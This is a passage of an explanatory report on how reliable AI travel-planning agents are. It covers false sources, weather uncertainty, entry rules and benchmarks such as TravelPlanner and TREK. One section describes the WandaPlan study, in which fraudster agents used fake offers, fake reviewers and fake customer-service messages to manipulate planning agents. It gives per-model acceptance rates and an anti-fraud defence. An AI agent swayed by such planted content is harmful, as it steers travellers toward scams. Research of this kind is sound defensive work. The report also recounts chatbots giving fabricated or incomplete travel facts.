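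*VeriTrip* requires citations, but none of its scores measures whether a cited document supports the plan. An agent can copy the right opening hours, cite the wrong page and get full marks for the hours. The answer key comes from the same collection of documents, so a detail counts as correct if it agrees with the collection. If a hotel page in the collection had the wrong address, an agent that repeated it could be marked correct.

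*VeriTrip* tested the effect of adding misleading documents about sights. These documents lowered GPT-4o-mini's delivery rate from 58% to 49%, but its factual reliability only from 48.9% to 47.3%. GPT-4o's result is unclear, because the paper gives its factual reliability with misleading documents as 52.7% in one place and 56.1% in another. The second figure is also its score without them.

### Hot springs that existed only on a web page

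In July 2025, the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian company, published an article about the seven best hot-spring experiences in Tasmania "for 2026". One was Weldborough Hot Springs, which the article described as a favourite among hikers. Weldborough is a real town in the north-east of the island, but it has no hot springs. The list also included the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, according to Saueurs in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*.

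The company had outsourced its marketing to a third party that used AI. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that the owner normally reviews every post but was abroad when this one went online. In September, Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, began to receive calls about the springs. The calls rose to about five a day, and two or three people a day came to the hotel looking for the springs. Saueurs adds that a group of 24 drivers made a detour. The company has since deleted the article.

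The first press report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) is from 21 January 2026, six months after the article appeared. While the article was online, any search tool could have returned it to a travel-planning agent. Neither Ralphs nor Saueurs describes an agent that repeated it, but such an agent would have passed the first three questions. It could have linked to a working page that recommended the springs. The "2026" in the title would have made the page look current, and a tour company seems like a reasonable source for a tourist attraction.

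If the error is in the source, as it may have been with the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", comparing the plan with the tool output would not reveal it, because the two would match.

The agent needs an independent second source to catch the error. Two travel blogs praising the springs are little better than one if one copied the other. A map or an official tourism site would be better, but both often omit small places, so a place's absence doesn't prove that it is invented. When only one page mentions a place, the agent can tell the traveller so and suggest phoning before a long drive. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher whom Ralphs quotes, recommends using guidebooks, travel agents and review websites, and asking hosts. In this case, a travel company was the source of the error, and one call to Probert would have corrected it.

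### A festival that nobody held

On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in Jurilovca, in eastern Romania, for a festival of fish soup made by the Lipovans, a local minority. The festival is real, but nobody organised it in 2026. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) reports that the mayor said he had asked ChatGPT, which told him the festival was taking place that weekend.

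Accounts disagree about how many people came. Tescan puts the number in the hundreds, and Milutinović (2026), in *Pitali smo ChatGPT, rekao je da se održava*, puts it at more than 100. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* gives a figure in the thousands, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Ten full coaches with 50 seats each would carry 500 people, so a figure in the hundreds is the most plausible. The OECD entry also states that other AI systems confirmed the festival, but it doesn't name them. The mayor's experience shows that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, but not how many of the visitors, or the people who booked their coaches, had relied on an AI system.

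The error does not appear to be a case of stale data, which means data that were once correct but no longer are. The festival had taken place before, but a page about the 2025 festival is still correct about 2025 and never supported a date in 2026. Stale data could explain the error only if ChatGPT had used a source that was right about the 2026 festival when it was published, such as an announcement that the organisers later withdrew. The news reports mention no such announcement.

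On the published evidence, the answer is therefore better classed as fabricated. That verdict is provisional, because nobody has published a record of what ChatGPT searched for and found. Such a record would settle the question:

| What the record shows | Type of error | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Fabricated | Searching before answering |
| An announcement of the 2026 festival, later withdrawn | Stale | Checking again shortly before the trip |
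| A page about the 2025 festival | Goes beyond the evidence | Requiring a source that names the year |
| A page that wrongly listed the festival for 2026 | False source | Asking the organisers |

If nobody organises an event, there may be no cancellation notice to find. For example, a search for "Jurilovca festival cancelled" could return nothing because nobody planned the festival. An agent should therefore look for evidence that an event will take place this year, and not treat the lack of a cancellation notice as confirmation.

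### Offers designed to deceive

Some sources, unlike the Tasmanian company, publish false information on purpose. *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test environment called WandaPlan to find out whether such sources deceive agents. One agent divided up the traveller's request, and others searched real booking sites, such as Booking.com and Skyscanner, and extracted the offers. A summary agent ranked the offers, and a confirmation agent decided whether to keep the chosen one when new information arrived. The researchers tested eight models as the summary and confirmation agents and used GPT-4o for all the other roles, including the fraudsters.

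They tested three kinds of fraud:

- In misinformation fraud, the summary agent received four real offers mixed with four fake ones. The agents failed if a fake offer came first.
- In multi-person fraud, up to four fake reviewers criticised the chosen hotel or flight and recommended another.
- In multi-round fraud, a fake customer-service representative tried to change the confirmation agent's mind over as many as four rounds of conversation.

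The table shows how often the agents accepted a fraudulent hotel, a fraudulent flight or both, with four reviewers and four rounds:

| Model | Misinformation | Multi-person | Multi-round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 96% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 59% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 95% | 66% |
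| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 96% | 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37% is probably too low. It implies that the hotel and flight were both genuine slightly more often than the flight was, whether or not the hotel was, which is impossible.

An agent that ranked the real and fake offers at random would put a fake hotel or flight first in 75% of trips. Five of the eight models did so more often, so they favored the fake offers. In one example, Mixtral 8x7B chose a New York suite at $20 a night with a rating of 9.9. Given the same list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the real hotels first, citing their thousands of reviews and normal prices, and treated the very cheap rooms as suspicious.

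Most models recognised fake flights more easily than fake hotels. GPT-4o put a real flight first in 50% of cases but a real hotel in only 22%. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because flight listings consist mainly of facts, while hotel listings contain more description and opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with hotels.

Adding fake reviewers made the agents much easier to persuade. With one fake reviewer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept both original choices in 98% of trips, but with four it did so in 28%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 50% to zero. The agents treated repeated comments as independent evidence, although each fake reviewer had read the earlier comments and built on them.

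But the multi-person results may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers counted every changed answer as a failure. In one conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the Michelberger Hotel in Berlin after four comments about crowds and noise near its first choice. The Michelberger is a real hotel, and a human traveller might have switched for the same reasons. The confirmation agent also had to decide from the text alone, without looking up the hotel.

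The researchers also tested an existing open-source travel planner that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top-ranked hotel was real in only 13% of cases, and the figure for flights was the same. With the same model, the researchers' own system reached 78% for hotels and 63% for flights. Yao and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that the open-source planner's instructions emphasised low costs. An agent that looks for the lowest price tends to select the offers most likely to be wrong, as also happens with outdated fares.

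As a defence, the researchers added an anti-fraud agent, again using GPT-4o, which labelled suspicious offers and messages before the other agents decided. For most models, the share of attempts in which they resisted the fraud rose by at least 40 percentage points. All models became clearly better at resisting misinformation fraud. But stronger models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often did worse overall with the defence, probably because GPT-4o was easy to deceive and gave them bad advice.

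The gains on the other two kinds of fraud are hard to interpret. The anti-fraud agent's instructions included information a real agent wouldn't have, namely that the traveller had already chosen a safe option and was receiving messages meant to change that choice. Every attempt at persuasion was also fraudulent, so an agent that ignored all new information would have scored 100%, but it would also ignore a genuine warning that the hotel had closed for repairs. A better test would mix honest messages with fraudulent ones and count false alarms.

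All eight models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to deceive. But Yao and colleagues deliberately made the fraudulent content obvious to humans, and a fake room at $130 a night would be harder to spot than one at $20.

### Fake listings on booking platforms

Restricting agents to well-known booking platforms would keep out many bad sources, but these platforms can contain fake listings too. On 21 October 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Booking.com under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud* lists three concerns: fraudulent listings, scams that exploit guests' reservation data, and paid-for listings without clear labels.

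The fraudulent listings include properties that don't exist and impersonation, according to Xinhua's *EU opens probe into Booking.com over scams, advertising transparency* (2026). The Commission is investigating whether Booking.com properly assessed and reduced these risks, and opening the case doesn't mean that the company broke the law. *AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026) reports that Booking.com says it is cooperating fully. The article also mentions a Dutch consumer report that counted 1,072 fraud notifications in early 2026, ten times as many as before. Neither that figure nor the announcement of the case shows what share of listings are fake, which could be very small.

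A fake listing on a real platform is particularly hard for an agent to detect. The hotel tool returns a name, photos, a price and a working link, so the plan matches its source exactly. Checking the price again doesn't help, because the platform can confirm that the room is still available at $150 a night even if the hotel doesn't exist. The agent would need evidence from outside the platform, such as the hotel's own phone number or an entry in an official register, and would have to make sure that the fraudster hadn't supplied that too.

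Paid rankings can mislead an agent even when every hotel is real. Some hotels pay Booking.com a higher commission to appear more prominently in its search results. If an agent's hotel tool returned these results without labelling the paid positions, the agent could treat a high position as evidence of quality and recommend, as the best match, a hotel that paid for its ranking.

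## Weather, entry rules and safety advice

An agent can have a genuine, current source and still claim more than the source supports. This happens easily with weather, because travellers often ask about days that nobody can forecast yet. A weather tool may return four kinds of data, and each supports a different statement:

| Kind of data | What it is | What the agent could tell the Boston couple |
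|---|---|---|
| Observation | A measurement of present or past weather | "It rained in Sintra this morning." |
| Forecast | A prediction for a stated place and time | "There is a 20% chance of rain on Saturday." |
| Seasonal average | A summary of the same time of year over many years | "It rains on about three days in ten in mid-March." |
| Official warning | A notice from an authority about a hazard in a stated area and period | "The weather service warns of strong winds until 18:00." |

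The figures here and in the examples below are invented. All four kinds can reach the agent as a date, a place and a few numbers, so the program around the model should label each one.

### How far ahead a forecast works

The couple have planned their walk near Sintra for 13 March. On 5 December, they ask the agent whether 12 March will be drier.

Forecast skill means accuracy compared with a baseline such as the seasonal average. The American Meteorological Society's *Weather Analysis and Forecasting* (2021) puts the limit of discernible skill at about eight days for weather patterns covering a large part of a continent. Forecasts of specific weather more than one to two weeks ahead typically have low accuracy.

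NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives simpler figures on a page for schools, *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?* A five-day forecast is accurate about 90% of the time, a seven-day forecast about 80%, and a forecast for ten or more days ahead about half the time. The page doesn't define "accurate", so these figures are only a rough guide.

AI has improved forecasts, but not enough to help the couple in December. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing regular AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI forecasts have 5% to 15% lower errors than its physics-based system for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to one extra day of warning. Weeks three and four remain very difficult to forecast.

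*The Forecast Skill Horizon*, an older analysis of ECMWF forecasts, found that forecasts of the weather at a particular place and moment had some skill 16 to 23 days ahead. This is compatible with the eight-day figure, because a forecast only slightly better than the baseline still has some skill. The couple are asking about weather 97 days ahead, far beyond either limit.

| When the couple ask about 12 March | What the agent can honestly give |
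|---|---|
| 5 December, 97 days ahead | The average for mid-March |
| 12 February, 28 days ahead | The average, perhaps with an outlook for wetter or drier weather than usual |
| 5 March, 7 days ahead | A forecast for the day, which may still change |
| 10 March, 2 days ahead | A more detailed forecast and any official warnings |

Some services publish forecasts for months ahead, but these don't describe single days. ECMWF's *About our forecasts* lists seasonal forecasts up to a year ahead. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, explains that its three-month outlook reflects broad trends and not day-to-day weather. The couple might learn from such an outlook that the season will probably be wetter than usual, but not which day to walk.

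In December, there is no useful forecast for 12 or 13 March, and the seasonal average is almost the same for both days, so an agent has no basis for recommending 12 March as the drier day. A good answer would be: "It rains on about 30% of days in mid-March. There is no useful forecast for either day yet, so I suggest checking from 5 March."

### How weather data turn into overconfident advice

Suppose the weather tool covers only the next 15 days and ignores dates outside that range. The agent requests the forecast for 12 March, receives the one for 12 December, and tells the couple their walk will be sunny. The forecast may be excellent, but it is for the wrong date. A program can catch this mismatch by comparing the date in the tool output with the date of the walk.

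The forecast can also be for the wrong place. Lisbon is on the coast and the walk is in the hills near Sintra, so a forecast for the city may miss cloud or showers on the path. Smaller weather features are harder to predict. The American Meteorological Society describes thunderstorm forecasts as covering the next few minutes to hours, so even a good forecast from the previous evening can't rule out a local storm.

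An agent goes beyond the evidence if it presents a historical average as a forecast. For example, a weather tool might fill in distant dates with averages from past years and return "12 March, 17°C, 30% rain", which the agent then reports as "expect a mild, dry day". Checking the date and place against the request won't reveal the error, because both match. The program needs to distinguish forecasts from averages, and it can treat any supposed daily forecast for a date months away as an average unless the service shows otherwise.

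News headlines can contain a similar error. The Met Office's *‘Exact date’ weather forecast headlines and where they come from* points out that headlines about long-range forecasts don't always convey the uncertainty. An agent that searches the web could find one of these headlines and cite it correctly, but the couple would still get a date that the forecast can't support.

### What a 30% chance of rain means

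Rain forecasts that give a probability have to be judged over many days, because a single wet day does not make a forecast of a 30% chance wrong. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on.

Judging the quality of a rain forecast takes a lot of data, and one wet walk near Sintra is almost no evidence either way. If 100 independent days each have a 30% chance of rain, the expected number of wet days is 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so anything from 21 to 39 wet days would be unsurprising.

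Forecasts are overconfident if their probabilities are too extreme. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* shows a milder case, in which an event forecast at 65% happens about 55% of the time. Forecasters who know about such a gap can correct for it.

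A calibrated forecast can still be useless for choosing a day. If it rains on 30% of March days, a service that gives a 30% chance of rain every day that month is calibrated, but it never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one. A useful service also gives probabilities well above and below the average when the evidence justifies them, which forecasters call sharpness.

The agent can lose this information when it puts the probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models describe the likelihood and uncertainty of predicted events. The models generally used the same words for the same data, but the words often fit the probabilities poorly. Making the output more random improved calibration but reduced consistency. The scoring may explain part of the poor calibration, because it penalised models for avoiding extreme words even where caution was sensible.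 A travel-planning agent can avoid most of the problem by copying the percentage from the tool, with its date and place.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The couple need the percentage because the right decision depends on what they stand to lose. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the standard rule. If a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss L, and the bad event has probability p, then going without the precaution costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

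p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

Suppose the couple want to book a guided coastal tour for 12 March, which they would cancel if it rained. A refundable ticket costs $60 more and would save them $400 if they cancelled, so it saves money on average if the chance of rain is above 60/400, or 15%. The refund option is worth an average of $40 if the chance of rain is 10%, and $120 if it is 30%.

The rule also works in December, before any forecast for 12 March exists. In that case, Palmer and Richardson use the event's long-term frequency as its probability. If it rains on 30% of days in mid-March, the refundable ticket is a good buy.

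If an agent leaves out the probability, the couple can't make this decision themselves. At a 20% chance of rain, "it should be dry" fairly describes the most likely outcome, but 20% is above the couple's threshold. If they rely on that description and buy the ordinary ticket, they save $60 but take on an average loss of $80. Other travellers with the same forecast might reasonably choose differently, for example because they would enjoy the tour in the rain.

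Palmer and Richardson compared the two ways of presenting a forecast, using predictions of more than 5 mm of rain in a day in Europe in summer 2014. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast either predicts the rain or doesn't. An ensemble is a group of forecasts, and users can estimate the probability of rain from the share that predict it. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. For people with very low or very high ratios, the single forecast was no better than relying on the long-term average.

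Safety decisions typically have a very low ratio, because a cheap precaution prevents a serious loss. If a $50 taxi would avoid a dangerous descent that could cause $50,000 of harm, the taxi is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. Telling travellers that the descent is "probably fine" therefore doesn't give them enough information to decide. The rule also requires putting a price on the loss, which many people would refuse to do for an injury. In that case, the agent should give the probability and the possible consequence, and let the travellers decide.

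Sometimes a flexible plan is better than any forecast. The couple have three full days in Portugal, 12 to 14 March, and need only one dry day for their walk. If each day has a 30% chance of rain and the days are independent, the chance of at least one dry day is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Wet days tend to come together, so the real figure is lower, but probably still well above the 70% for a single day. When planning in December, the agent could leave the day of the walk open until March.

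### Replanning for rain, closures and crowds

*Trip+*, the June 2026 benchmark of travel conversations, tests whether agents revise a plan when conditions change. It has 153 conversations with 570 user messages, 11 traveller profiles, and fixed data on 40 Chinese cities. Agents can call 11 tools, including one that returns the daily weather, but their instructions make checking it optional.

The grading program has reference information that the agent can't see directly. This includes each city's daily temperature range, rainfall and hours of rain, and notes on the season, difficult local transfers, and events such as closures, crowds and traffic. For each event, it lists the place and time affected and the changes the agent should make.

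In the conversations about changing conditions, the traveller first asks for a full itinerary and then raises two problems in turn. The agent must return a complete new itinerary each time. If the problem is rain, the agent might move outdoor visits to a drier part of the day and add an indoor alternative. The program checks whether the agent acknowledged the event, revised the plan and still met the earlier requirements. It also applies rules for particular travellers. A plan for someone sensitive to heat gets full marks only if it includes at most 90 minutes outdoors between 11:00 and 15:00 and at most four hours outdoors in total.

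The researchers tested 18 models on all the conversations, including those about changes of budget or unclear requests:

| Model | Right kind of response | New requirements met | Earlier requirements kept | Feasibility checks passed | Stated requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 74% | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87% | 72% | 73% | 85% | 80% |
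| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 69% | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 82% | 68% | 68% | 67% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84% | 67% | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Hy3-preview | 89% | 67% | 76% | 72% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 67% | 71% | 68% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85% | 63% | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 60% | 56% | 68% | 69% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78% | 58% | 49% | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 56% | 55% | 77% | 81% |
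| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 54% | 56% | 65% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78% | 49% | 42% | 65% | 61% |
| GLM-4-32B | 51% | 47% | 32% | 52% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 69% | 46% | 25% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% | 44% | 38% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 34% | 20% | 10% | 69% | 72% |

Qwen3.5-122B usually gave the wrong kind of response, but it does reasonably well in the last two columns because they include only the cases in which the agent correctly returned a plan. Four language models also played the traveller and rated the plans from 1 to 5 for comfort and enjoyment. All 18 models averaged close to 3, which means acceptable.

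The researchers report separate results for changing conditions only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave the right kind of response 90% of the time, but its revised plans met only 60% of the new requirements and kept 77% of the earlier ones. The model therefore often failed to fix the problem even after the traveller had pointed it out. The 90% figure is less informative, and the researchers are too generous in concluding that the model reliably detects when a plan needs updating. The traveller's message raises the problem, and a full plan is the normal response to it, so an agent that always returned a plan would score well without detecting any change.

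The traveller simulation also found that 95% of Gemini's valid plans exposed travellers to uncomfortable weather, crowds or other conditions. This figure may be high partly because the definition is strict, since most sightseeing involves time outdoors. People who checked a sample of the ratings found that some ratings did not account for the weather during outdoor visits.

*Trip+* provides weather as a fixed record without probabilities, so it doesn't test how agents handle uncertainty. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) includes a more realistic situation, in which a typhoon affects a family's 20-day trip to Japan. The typhoon first appears in a low-confidence forecast and later in a high-confidence one, with landfall in the Kansai region on 11 and 12 May. At first, the agent should only watch the forecast. Once confidence is high, it should tell the family, propose a new plan for Kansai and wait for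 their permission before changing the itinerary.

### Official warnings

A warning from a weather service or local authority can include information that a forecast lacks, such as the danger to people and what they should do. Rocks may have fallen on the paths above Sintra even when the forecast is dry, and dry weather can raise the risk of forest fire. A path may also be unsafe when there is no warning, because the authority may not monitor it or may not have issued one yet.

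No published study seems to measure how often travel-planning agents find real official warnings and follow them. *LiveGeo* (2026) comes closest, with tasks in which an agent recommends a destination under changing conditions. For full marks, the agent must choose the right destination and retrieve all the required safety notices through designated apps. It must also reproduce their full descriptions word for word and add no safety information that the tools didn't return.

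It is sensible to require the agent to copy warnings word for word, because a paraphrase can weaken "do not enter" to "take care". But the designated apps make the task easier than a real trip, where the agent must first work out which authority is responsible. Warnings can expire or change within hours, so the agent should include the time of issue and a link to the current version.

Some systems produce their own safety ratings. *DangerMaps* (Oppenlaender, 2025) describes a map that divides a city into 75-metre squares and colours each from red (unsafe) to green (safe). A language model produces the ratings from retrieved information and adapts them to the user, such as a 35-year-old man walking alone in Helsinki. Such a map may help someone decide what to look into, but its fine grid can suggest more precision than the information supports. An agent that passes on "safety: 85 out of 100"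 should say that a language model, not the police or the city, produced the number.

### Rules that depend on the traveller

Visa rules, insurance requirements, compensation rights and government travel advice may be clear on an official page, but they can change before the trip and may not apply to a particular traveller. For example, the agent has been told that the couple live in Boston, but not which passports they hold. It has to ask, because if one of them is an Indian citizen, that person needs a visa for Portugal and the other may not.

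Travellers who ask too narrow a question can get a correct answer and still lack a document they need. In 2025, the Spanish influencers Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid planned to fly to Puerto Rico for a concert. Caldass said in a video that she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and been told no. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports that airline staff refused to let them board because they didn't have an ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires from many visitors who don't need a visa. Ata, in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, calls the advice incomplete, which seems fairer than "wrong" because the answer about the visa may have been correct.

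In another case, the answer itself appears to have been wrong. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), Mark Pollard missed a conference in Chile after ChatGPT told him he didn't need a visa. Both cases show that such errors have consequences, but neither conversation has been published, so it is unclear exactly how the errors arose.

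Airlines check passengers' documents against Timatic, a database of entry requirements run by IATA. An agent with access to Timatic could use the same information as check-in staff if it entered the right nationality and every transit country. Sahin (2026), in *The Cost of a Denied Boarding is More Than You Think*, estimates that each refused passenger costs the airline between $2,300 and $16,000. He heads Timatic at IATA, so he has an interest in a high figure.

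The UK consumer organisation Which? tested AI advice on travel rules as part of a wider study in September 2025. It asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel. Some questions contained deliberate mistakes. Experts rated the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored 71%, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, and Which? adjusted that tool's score accordingly.

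These scores cover all the subjects and all five criteria, so they don't mean that 71% of Perplexity's travel answers were correct. The individual errors are more useful for judging travel advice:

- Copilot said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed, which isn't true.
- Meta AI gave the wrong time limits and amounts for compensation after a delay.
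- All the tools suggested that compensation depends on the airline being at fault, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?* In fact, the airline has to prove that the circumstances were extraordinary, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have avoided the delay.
- ChatGPT said that travel insurance is compulsory for the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine border checks between them. The legal requirement applies only to people who travel on a visa.

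Which? adds that UK residents don't need a visa for the Schengen area. This correction is too broad, because the rule depends on nationality, and an Indian citizen living in London does need one. Experts missed this condition even while correcting a chatbot, so an agent should include it whenever it states the rule.

Some of the sources were also weak. When the researchers asked for a good time to book flights, AI Overviews relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. On another travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but followed different advice. The study tested general chatbots, not agents that book trips. The chatbots' makers have also released newer models since then, so the study doesn't show how often a current booking agent would make these mistakes.

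Booking agents may already know details that a chatbot would have to ask for. For example, EU compensation rules cover the Boston couple's flight home from Lisbon on any airline, but cover their flight out only if an EU airline operates it. An agent that has just chosen the flights can look up the airline and give the right answer for each direction. For entry rules, the agent should state the nationality it assumed, link to the official page, and give the date it read the page, so the couple know what to check again before they leave in March.

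## How benchmarks grade an itinerary

Researchers have to grade hundreds of an agent's plans to find out how often it makes the errors described so far. Reading each plan closely would take too long, so many benchmarks grade them with a program. The program needs a fixed database and a list of rules, and it can grade only plans in a format it can parse.

Benchmarks run agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment in which the tools return results from a fixed database. With live data, agents tested on different days would see different fares, which would make the test unfair, and nobody could check a month later whether a fare in a plan had ever existed.

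The rules break "a good plan" down into questions with yes-or-no answers. For the Boston couple's trip, a program could check that:

- the database contains every flight and hotel in the plan
- the hotel stay starts on the day the flight lands
- the flights and the hotel together cost no more than $2,000
- the plan leaves enough time to get from Lisbon to Sintra

Any plan that passes all four checks counts as correct, so the researchers don't need to know the best trip in advance. But the program needs exact names, dates and times, so it can't check a plan that says "fly out in the evening and stay somewhere central".

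### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind that many later studies have used. It contains 1,225 requests for trips in the United States, 1,000 of them for testing. The trips last three, five or seven days and visit one, two or three cities. Easy requests are for one traveller with a budget. Medium requests are for groups and add one requirement, such as a type of room. Hard requests add three such requirements.

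Twenty graduate students wrote valid plans for the requests, so each request has at least one solution. The researchers then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy.

The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They draw on nearly four million records, almost all of them flights, and the data are from 2022. The benchmark has three classes of constraint:

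- Environment constraints are limits of the database, such as two cities with no flight between them. They have no score of their own, because an agent that ignores them ends up inventing a flight or leaving a gap, and other rules catch both.
- Commonsense constraints are eight rules that a traveller wouldn't think to state. For example, everything in the plan must exist in the database, the route must make sense, and no restaurant may appear twice.
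- Hard constraints are what the traveller asked for: the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport.

The program reports two pass rates for the commonsense constraints and two for the hard ones. The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints met across all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that met every constraint of that class. The final pass rate is the share of plans that met all the constraints of both classes. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, had these results on the 1,000 test requests:

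| Measure | Agent searched for itself | Researchers supplied the information |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints, micro | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Commonsense constraints, macro | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Hard constraints, micro | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Hard constraints, macro | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Final pass rate | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The 0.6% pass rate means that six of 1,000 plans passed every check. No other model produced a valid plan when it had to do its own searching.

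The macro rate is much lower than the micro rate mostly because a plan must meet every rule to count, so an agent can get most details right and still produce very few usable plans. If a plan meets each of eight independent rules with probability 0.806, it meets all eight with probability 0.806⁸, or about 18%, close to the observed 15.2%.

Searching caused many of the failures. When GPT-4-Turbo searched for itself, only about a third of its plans relied entirely on information from the database, compared with roughly three-quarters when the researchers supplied the information. In some runs, the agent searched for the wrong dates, found nothing, and repeated the search until it had to stop. Even with the right information, it sometimes mixed up details, such as by using one flight number for both the outward and return flights.

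Xie and colleagues also tested a simple program that chose options by cost, without a language model. It met all the hard constraints on 31.8% of requests, more than GPT-4-Turbo did even with the information supplied. But each of its plans broke at least one commonsense rule, so its final pass rate was zero.

### Higher scores since 2024

Results on TravelPlanner have improved greatly, mainly through better software around the model and training on the task. *ATLAS* (2025) divides the work among several cooperating agents. *AutoRefine* (2026) turns records of earlier runs into reusable skills, helper agents and rules. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, specifically for TravelPlanner requests.

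| System | Number of requests | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5, without special training | 1,000 | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with an earlier multi-agent method | 180 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ATLAS | 180 | 44.4% |
| AutoRefine | 180 | 80.6% |

These figures don't form a single ranking. Some come from the 1,000 test requests and others from sets of 180. Researchers also use both of the original modes, as *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) does. When an agent receives all the information, its score doesn't measure how well it searches.

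The gains also don't show that the models have become better at planning trips in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than tripled when the researchers changed only the software around it. AutoRefine's score fell from 80.6% to 60.6% without its stored skills.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B passed 0.1% of the requests. It was trained first on about 1,200 successful runs by another model, then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more requests, with a reward calculated from TravelPlanner's rules. The trained model scored five times as high as Kimi-K2.5, but the reinforcement learning lowered its average accuracy on questions that required searching Wikipedia from 41.9% to 36.7%.

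TravelPlanner's score also depends on a second language model, which converts the agent's plain-text plan into structured data before the program applies the rules. This conversion could remove an error from the plan or introduce a new one. The 2026 training study still used a model for this step.

### How TREK sets its tasks

In TREK, the benchmark by Qi and colleagues that gives credit for refusing impossible trips, agents submit their plans through a tool with fixed fields for details such as flight numbers, hotel names and times. The program reads these fields directly, so no conversion is needed.

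TREK's database has 212,530 records: 107,195 flights, 55,814 attractions, 39,396 hotels and 10,125 rental cars. The 375 cities and their airports are real, but everything a traveller could book was generated by a program. Unlike real listings, which change and contradict each other, generated ones can be made consistent. For example, each flight's duration fits the distance between its airports. The researchers can therefore calculate with certainty whether a trip is possible in the database.

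Of the 800 tasks, 533 have a solution and 267 don't. The impossible tasks are split equally among requests for a hotel, attraction or type of car that isn't in the database, requests for a direct flight that doesn't exist, and requests with a budget below the lowest possible cost. About half of the solvable tasks have a budget only 2% to 10% above the cheapest valid plan, so an agent that chooses carelessly will overspend.

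Most requests also mention one or more of 13 types of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "with pets". TREK applies nine tests, though not every test applies to every task:

- Requested items: the plan includes everything the traveller named and covers every day and night.
- No invented items: every flight, hotel, attraction and car exists in the database.
- Unstated needs: the bookings have facilities that suit the type of traveller.
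- Single-city coverage: on a trip to one city, the plan books that city.
- Multi-city coverage: on a longer route, the plan books every city.
- Budget: the trip costs no more than the limit, based on the database's prices and not on the total the agent states.
- Opening hours: every visit takes place while the attraction is open and lasts long enough.
- Travel time: the traveller can get from each event to the next in time.
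- Refusal: the agent plans a possible trip, and refuses an impossible one with the correct reason.

A solvable task counts as passed only if the plan gets full marks on every test that applies.

### What the tests accept and reject

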